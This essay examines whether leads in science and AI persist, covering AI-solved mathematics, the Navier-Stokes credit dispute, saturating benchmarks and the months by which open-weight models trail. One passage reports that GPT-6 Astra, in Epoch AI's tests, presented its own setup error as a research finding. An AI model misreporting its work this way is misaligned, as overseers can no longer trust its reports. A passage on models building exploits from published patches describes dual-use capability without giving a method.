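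Governments might act on the belief that a lead would be decisive, even if they are wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, warn that states could enter an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to counter rivals' AI-equipped forces, much as the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A government that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead has less reason to attack before that lead appears.

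## Does scientific discovery run out, and who keeps the lead?

Better weapons depend on earlier discoveries about metals, fuels or electronics. A lead in science can therefore become a military lead, but only while there is something left to discover. A single problem can be solved for good, but a field of research continues because answers raise new questions. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and they have been studying how cells copy DNA and switch parts of it on and off ever since.

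### A problem with nothing left to find

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they draw graphics or run a language model. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the ordinary method needs n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can split large matrices into quarters, split those again, and make the same saving at every level. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n^2.81.

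The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to. Each working method gives an upper bound on it, just as driving across town in 20 minutes shows that the fastest possible time is 20 minutes or less. A lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. The exponent can't be below 2, since every method has to write down all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

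| Date | Upper bound | Lower bound | Operations at the upper bound for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 2 | 1 trillion |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 2 | 170 billion |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 2 | 3.2 billion |
| 2024 | 2.371 | 2 | 3.1 billion |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 billion |
| November 2026 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

The last column leaves out constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a lower exponent is useless in practice.

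OpenAI published both of the 2026 results, which its AI models had found. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the lower bound. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and shows that it could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network. These networks test whether the words in a list are all different, and a separate proof shows that they can't shrink below a certain size. OpenAI therefore concludes that no faster method can exist and that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

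Nobody, however intelligent, will ever find a better exponent. Two rivals who both know the best method are therefore permanently tied, as the argument from draws predicts. But the record before 2026 was a poor guide to where this limit was. Between 1990 and 2024 the upper bound fell by only about 0.005, so it looked close to its limit. It then fell by 0.12 within a few weeks. Maier suggests that the true value explains why the older methods stalled, but they stalled well above it.

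### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics as a whole shows no sign of being finished. In the six months before December 2026, people and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* had estimated a half-life of about 100 years for notable conjectures. At that rate, a list of 100 would lose one problem every year and a half, so the recent pace is about 90 times as fast.

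This could be the start of a long run of results, or AI could be using up the problems within its reach. We can't tell which from the count, because a fixed list only gets shorter. If the remaining 68 problems are no harder for AI than the first 32 were, AI would resolve about 22 of them in the next six months at the same success rate. If models at least as good resolved far fewer, that would suggest that the accessible problems on this list were running out, though mathematicians would have posed new problems in the meantime.

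Most attempts still fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them in October. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. But a failed attempt doesn't show that a problem will stay out of reach for long. In August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not solved any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI solved one of the seven the following month.

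The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0* that there are infinitely many mathematical problems, with no limit on their difficulty, and that most of those at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. This means mathematicians will always have something left to prove, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems will matter as much. Anyone can produce trivial new problems by asking for the next digit of some constant. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American thinks that most of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a favourite test for AI, have no wider implications.

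A better sign of abundance is whether solutions help to solve other problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that related techniques solved other important problems within days of one AI result last summer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite technique in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could do many new things with them.

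Limited human understanding could slow mathematical progress while there is still plenty left to discover. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, considers it plausible that human understanding will stall if universities don't adapt, and possibly mathematical progress too, even with AI systems far better than any mathematician.

### Do new ideas get harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they define

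research productivity = growth rate of the technology / number of researchers

and estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of about 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year and halved every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that it halves every 13 years.

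The main objection is that the result depends on measuring progress as a percentage. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew by a factor of about three million. The number added each year grew by the same factor, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 18. Research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher, therefore rose about 165,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues can reply that a thousand extra transistors transformed a chip in 1971 and would make no difference to one today. Percentages are probably the better measure for chips, but the choice of measure matters, as it did with chess ratings and the speed of self-improvement.

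Their measure also can't distinguish ideas becoming harder to find from researchers duplicating work. Suppose competing chipmakers repeat so much of each other's research that useful work grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. Eighteen times as many researchers then do 4.2 times as much useful work, so productivity has fallen by 76% per unit of useful work, compared with 94% per researcher.

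If ideas do get harder to find, followers benefit. The leader has to work on the harder ideas while its rivals still have easier ones ahead of them, many of which they can copy. A leader whose research budget stays the same will slow down, and its lead will shrink even if discovery has no ceiling.

The recent results in mathematics don't show that this trend has ended, because research effort rose too. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the cost per published result, including failures, was about $1,000 to $11,000. By contrast, OpenAI told reporters that its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, cost millions of dollars (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The most famous problems may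 therefore cost hundreds or thousands of times as much to solve as typical ones.

### Fields that need experiments

Tao says AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics because computers can check proofs, most of the earlier literature is available digitally, and a proof requires no experiment. A chemist with an equally good AI system still has to make the compound and see what it does.

When scientists average repeated measurements, the random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If an instrument collects data at a constant rate, the error after one year is halved by the end of year four and halved again by the end of year sixteen. A better analysis can extract more from the data, and a better experiment design may avoid the problem, but faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the wait.

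A mistaken result also does more harm where checking is slow. OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other new results from the same release. Mathematicians can check each proof without running an experiment. But a drug company that bases a new medicine on a wrong theory about a disease may not find out until patients in a large trial fail to improve.

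New instruments can reopen a field that seemed exhausted. Astronomers had studied the sky for centuries before the first radio telescopes revealed objects that nobody had suspected. Experimental fields may therefore progress in bursts, and whoever owns the new instrument is likely to lead each burst.

### Who gets the credit?

Equal rivals in science rarely draw, because credit goes to whoever finds a result first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that this recognition is the main reward scientists receive for original work, which is why even modest people fight over it. Scientists have to publish to get credit, and then everyone else can use the result.

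Rivals often reach the same result independently. In the early 1960s, Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, some involving six or more people or teams. Merton concluded that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries that seem to have been made only once would have been made again if rivals hadn't stopped when they saw the result in print. If so, the leader's absence would usually delay a discovery rather than prevent it.

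The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree.

| Number of finders | Apples in Price's example | Discoveries counted by Merton and Barber |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
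| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

In the example, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. Scientists can therefore often make the same discovery while many others go unmade. If some problems attract more scientists than others, that would explain the excess in the last row, though Merton and Barber's list was not a random sample. Two AI companies would likewise make the same discovery more often on famous problems than on obscure ones.

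When rivals do work on the same problem, a head start matters more if both work fast. Suppose two laboratories have the same fixed chance of solving it each day. If a solution takes 300 days on average, a laboratory that starts 30 days late still finishes first about 45% of the time. If it takes 10 days on average, the late starter wins less than 3% of the time. So if AI speeds up research for everyone, a lead of a few weeks can become more valuable.

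### The Navier–Stokes dispute

One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems.

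Buckmaster says the pair made significant progress in August and that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI's researchers then used a single prompt to have their model finish the work. He also raised the possibility that the pair's private work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had played a role. By his account, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Live Science dates this remark to a meeting on 6 September.

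OpenAI denies that it took the pair's work. Mills reports that the company says it began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that about 10,000 AI agents then worked on the remaining ones. OpenAI says it didn't access the pair's user data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear different. But the company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

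Comparing the two proofs may not settle the matter. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so similarities could come from that shared source. Differences wouldn't show that OpenAI had learned nothing useful, since a rumour about which approach works can save a rival a long search. The European Mathematical Society (2026) stressed that the solution did not come "out of a vacuum", and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

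Both sides agree that rumours prompted OpenAI to start. A researcher can therefore lose a lead before anyone copies their work, because rivals who hear that a problem is solvable know where to spend their money. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) notes that the pair published their own results in a hurry. OpenAI was first in September, but in November the pair released a proof of blow-up that needs no outside force, a result that *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists among the year's breakthroughs.

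A firm public claim can have the opposite effect to a rumour. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing a theorem on a conference slide and never writing up the proof. Others then had no reason to write it up, because Bessis already had the credit.

### What keeps a scientific lead alive?

Published results spread quickly. OpenAI released its faster method for matrix multiplication on 2 October. By 27 October, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained the method and given an explicit version. Other researchers also re-proved or extended the result. Another of OpenAI's October papers ruled out part of the region in which the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could have failed. It was the strongest result of its kind for 45 days, until Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude,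 proved the whole hypothesis.

Keeping a discovery secret can preserve a lead for longer, but the discoverer forgoes credit in the meantime and may lose it to someone else. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians competed in public problem-solving contests and kept their best methods to themselves. Antonio Fior had learned a secret way to solve certain cubic equations and challenged Niccolò Tartaglia in 1535. Tartaglia rediscovered the method shortly before the deadline and solved all 30 of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. In the 1970s, British government mathematicians invented a form of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. They kept it secret, and academics in the United States got the credit after finding it independently within a few years.

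A laboratory can gain more from secrecy if each result helps it find the next. OpenAI used its two new results to solve Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers before outsiders could read either of them. If it had published each result immediately, a rival might have used them to solve the problem first. With faster AI, a laboratory could find many results that build on one another during even a short delay before publication.

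Companies can also keep their means of discovery private while publishing results that others can check and use. OpenAI had not released its model and, according to Leech and colleagues, published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs. The computer scientist Henry Yuen was pleased that one of OpenAI's proofs started from Yuen's published work. But Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* calls the accompanying summary of the model's reasoning "opaque", because the key step appears as a leap of intuition.

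Scarce equipment protects a lead in a similar way. For years, the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, although much of the physics behind them was public. Unwritten skill also slows copying in science, as it does with advanced weapons. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded using published descriptions alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

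An AI company's skill at research is partly of this kind, since its staff may not be able to explain why a model has good ideas. But a trained model is a file, so a rival that stole it and had enough computers to run it would get the skill too, whereas a spy who copied an experienced laser builder's notes would not get the builder's skill.

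## Which AI abilities level off first, and where would leads remain?

AI developers copy one another much as scientists do, so a follower often reaches the leader's present level some months later. How much that delay matters depends on how fast the ability is improving. For a follower that trails by a fixed time, roughly

gap in results = time lag × current rate of improvement

Suppose the leader's score on some task after t years is

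score = 100 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t = 0 is the moment it reaches 50. The score rises slowly at first, fastest around 50, and slowly again near 100. The table shows a follower that is always half a year behind.

| t | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Follower's failures for each of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 50 | 38 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88 | 82 | 6 | 1.5 |
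| 5 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The rivals succeed about equally often at both ends of the curve, at first because neither can do the task and later because both nearly always can. But near the top the follower still fails about 1.6 times as often as the leader, which matters wherever a single failure decides the outcome. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each as reliable as in the last row, and one failure ruins it. If failures are independent, the leader completes 51% of such projects and the follower 33%, an 18-point gap that is larger than the single-step gap anywhere on the curve.

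If both rivals keep improving, their performance on 100-step projects also levels off, but about 4.6 years later than on single steps. Performance on 10,000-step projects levels off another 4.6 years after that. In this model, the projects where a lead is visible keep getting longer.

### Tests that run out before the ability does

A score can stop rising because the ability has reached its limit or because the test has no harder questions. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a program learns to handle unfamiliar game-like environments, became almost useless for ranking the best models within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, according to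 ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The newer model scored 70.3% with the standard setup and the older one scored 62.7%, a lead of 7.6 points. With the adapted setup, the newer model leads by 0.1 points.

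GPT-6 Astra already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. A later model that solved the same levels in half as many actions could gain at most 0.1 points. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model has reached the limit of what ARC-AGI-3 and the security test ExploitBench can measure. It also reports a score of 98% on level 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, although many mathematical problems remain unsolved.

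Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from better test conditions. OpenAI found in July that the earlier setup had discarded its model's reasoning and dropped parts of long conversations, and that changing these two settings tripled the score. A trailing developer can copy a change like that much faster than it can train a better model.

A nearly saturated test can also make a copy look almost as good as the original. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives results for DeepSeek's R1 and for smaller models trained on its answers. On the mathematics test MATH, R1 scored 97.3% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. On the harder AIME problems, they scored 79.8% and 55.5%, a gap of 24.3 points.

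### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions that are easy for most people to look for failures that ordinary scores don't show. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill with small changes in names, order or layout.

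The researchers collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. From these they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 right for only 86% of the groups on average. The last column below shows what the result would be if every attempt at every question had the same independent chance of failing.

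| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The first of these models leads the last by 6.6 points, and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. But all four did better than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts, because a model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The earlier calculation for 100-step projects therefore probably exaggerates. A model that always fails at one kind of step can still complete every project that doesn't include it, and a model that checks its work can correct some failures before they do harm.

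AI performance seems to be levelling off sooner on tasks with words and symbols than on tasks with images. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Among the nine best models, scores for getting all 16 right differed by up to 15 points on mathematical and symbolic questions and up to 28 points on visual ones. Longer reasoning helped little with images. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 points on the mathematical questions but by only 3 on the visual ones.

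These figures describe known weak spots, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Human testers without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, so the best models now beat a typical person on a single try. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the newest models is no longer about simple errors and is harder to describe, though AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

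### Two models with the same index score

The leading developers are nearly tied on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single measure. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In November, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on this index and trailed it by three points on another.

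Epoch AI also gives models work that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means the organisation could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined tasks like coding than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

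The next versions also fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met it, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so the tie between its two leaders may not hold for other kinds of work.

Two rivals can tie on average while each is clearly the better choice for some jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was poor at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar pattern. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored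 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

On some tasks, the benefit of greater ability levels off once the customer is satisfied. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A rival that makes slightly better charts gains little if employers already have good enough ones. Forecasting and written persuasion may also level off early, because AI forecasters now match professionals and readers have limited patience for more arguments, but neither ability has been shown to have reached its limit.

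### How many months separate the developers?

The clearest measurements of how far followers trail the leaders are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on tests with secret questions.

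The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that open-weight models trailed the frontier in computer security by four to seven months, down from an estimated six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese developers' models and the best US models since 2023.

| Follower and ability | Lag in months | Source |
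|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, computer security (July 2026) | 4–7 | AISI |
| Open-weight models, computer security (October 2026) | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |
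| Chinese models, overall index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The furniture test shows how the same time lag can produce a large or small gap in scores. The test consists of questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or 5.2 points a month. At that rate, a follower seven months behind should score about 44%, a gap of 36 points. If both continued along an S-shaped curve like the one above, the gap would shrink to about one point 20 months later, even though the follower would still be seven months behind.

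Most of these estimates measure the time since a leader first reached the follower's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, based on when GPT-5.4 reached the same index score of 51. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the estimate doesn't measure how long GLM-5.2's developer would need to reach that score. If the leader has just made an unusually large advance, the next lag may be longer. AISI gives this warning about two closed models from April 2026, whose gains in computer security were among the largest it had seen.

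Observers also disagree about how close the Chinese developers are. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes the US lead as less clear since the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in computer security than the strongest closed US models, although it thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in that field when it came out.

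Meanwhile, the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, by Epoch AI's estimate 13-fold a year. At that rate, today's best performance would cost about 2.4 times less in four months. The savings vary widely. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and, at list prices, would have paid $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out five months later. In a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for $46 instead of $85.

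### Where leads might remain

The best direct evidence of a longer lag comes from long projects. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations, and AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked security skills or the ability to carry out a long plan.

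Models can also still improve a lot on long projects. The Decoder describes a test of 91 office tasks on which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several documents. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Leads become harder to detect as projects get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

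In computer security, reliability matters more to the defender than to the attacker, because a defender who fixes 99 flaws out of 100 still leaves one to exploit. Open-weight models lag closed ones by several months. Developers of closed models can give defenders early access, so that defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good open-weight model.

But fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaws were. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker needs only a model good enough to understand the fix, even if the defender needed a better one to discover the flaw. So a defender that takes weeks to install updates may lose most of the benefit of its lead. Whether better AI will favour attackers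 or defenders in the long run is still conjecture.

Physical experiments could preserve a lead even between developers with equally good models. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that 35 of 322 lab-made proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets, a success rate of 11%. OpenAI had to have all 322 made and tested to find out which ones worked. Suppose a rival's model succeeds twice as often, but its laboratory can test only 100 proteins in the same time. The rival would find about 22 that work, against OpenAI's 35. The success rate can rise at most about ninefold, to 100%, whereas a company can keep adding laboratories. However, nobody has yet shown that laboratory capacity decides contests between AI developers.

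The case for private data is more speculative. A company with millions of customers can learn from their corrections, and its rivals can't download those records. The difference between public and private tests in the table suggests that some followers tune their models to public tests, which would make them look closer to the leader than they are. It doesn't show that customer data create a lead.

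Private data can also leak through a model's answers. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of R1's answers are enough to train a smaller model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. A data lead should last longest when the leader doesn't give others access to its model or when the useful information doesn't appear in the answers.

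Computing capacity is easier to measure. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which develops the GLM models) combined. More computing allows more experiments and larger models. It also helps after an ability has levelled off, because a company that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model can attempt ten times as many projects. The essay treats computing as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but says the evidence is limited.

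### Copying and cheaper computing

That tenfold difference in spending is also the best argument against lasting leads, because the followers trail by months when they should be years behind if computing decided everything. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind, and in May 2026 that they were about four months behind. The lag has stayed short even though the leaders spent heavily to widen their lead.

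Followers can save effort in several ways. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. Training on a leader's answers saves even more effort. Epoch AI's author guesses that this shrinks a tenfold computing gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

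Falling prices also weaken a leader's advantage. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that only the richest company can afford today would cost a tenth as much in 11 months. Once a model is good enough for a job, customers have little reason to pay for a better one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If so, followers can compete for much of a leader's most profitable business within a year.

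The leads in laboratories and computing could also shrink. Followers can hire outside laboratories, and chipmakers can build more chips. In its essay, Epoch AI mentions smuggling and renting computers abroad as ways around US export controls. Renting has since become harder. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a US rule that took effect in November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

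These arguments are strongest for tasks that stay the same. The leader also benefits from cheaper computing and can copy its followers' published methods, so neither gives the followers an advantage on the newest tasks. Even a follower that knew every method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept improving. As in the catch-up model, the same delay leaves a follower further behind if AI speeds up the leader's research. The essay's author thought in April that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

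Developers can also stop selling access to their best models, which would leave followers without those models' answers to train on. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from a model it had not released. The lags in the table compare released models, so they may understate how far ahead the leaders are.
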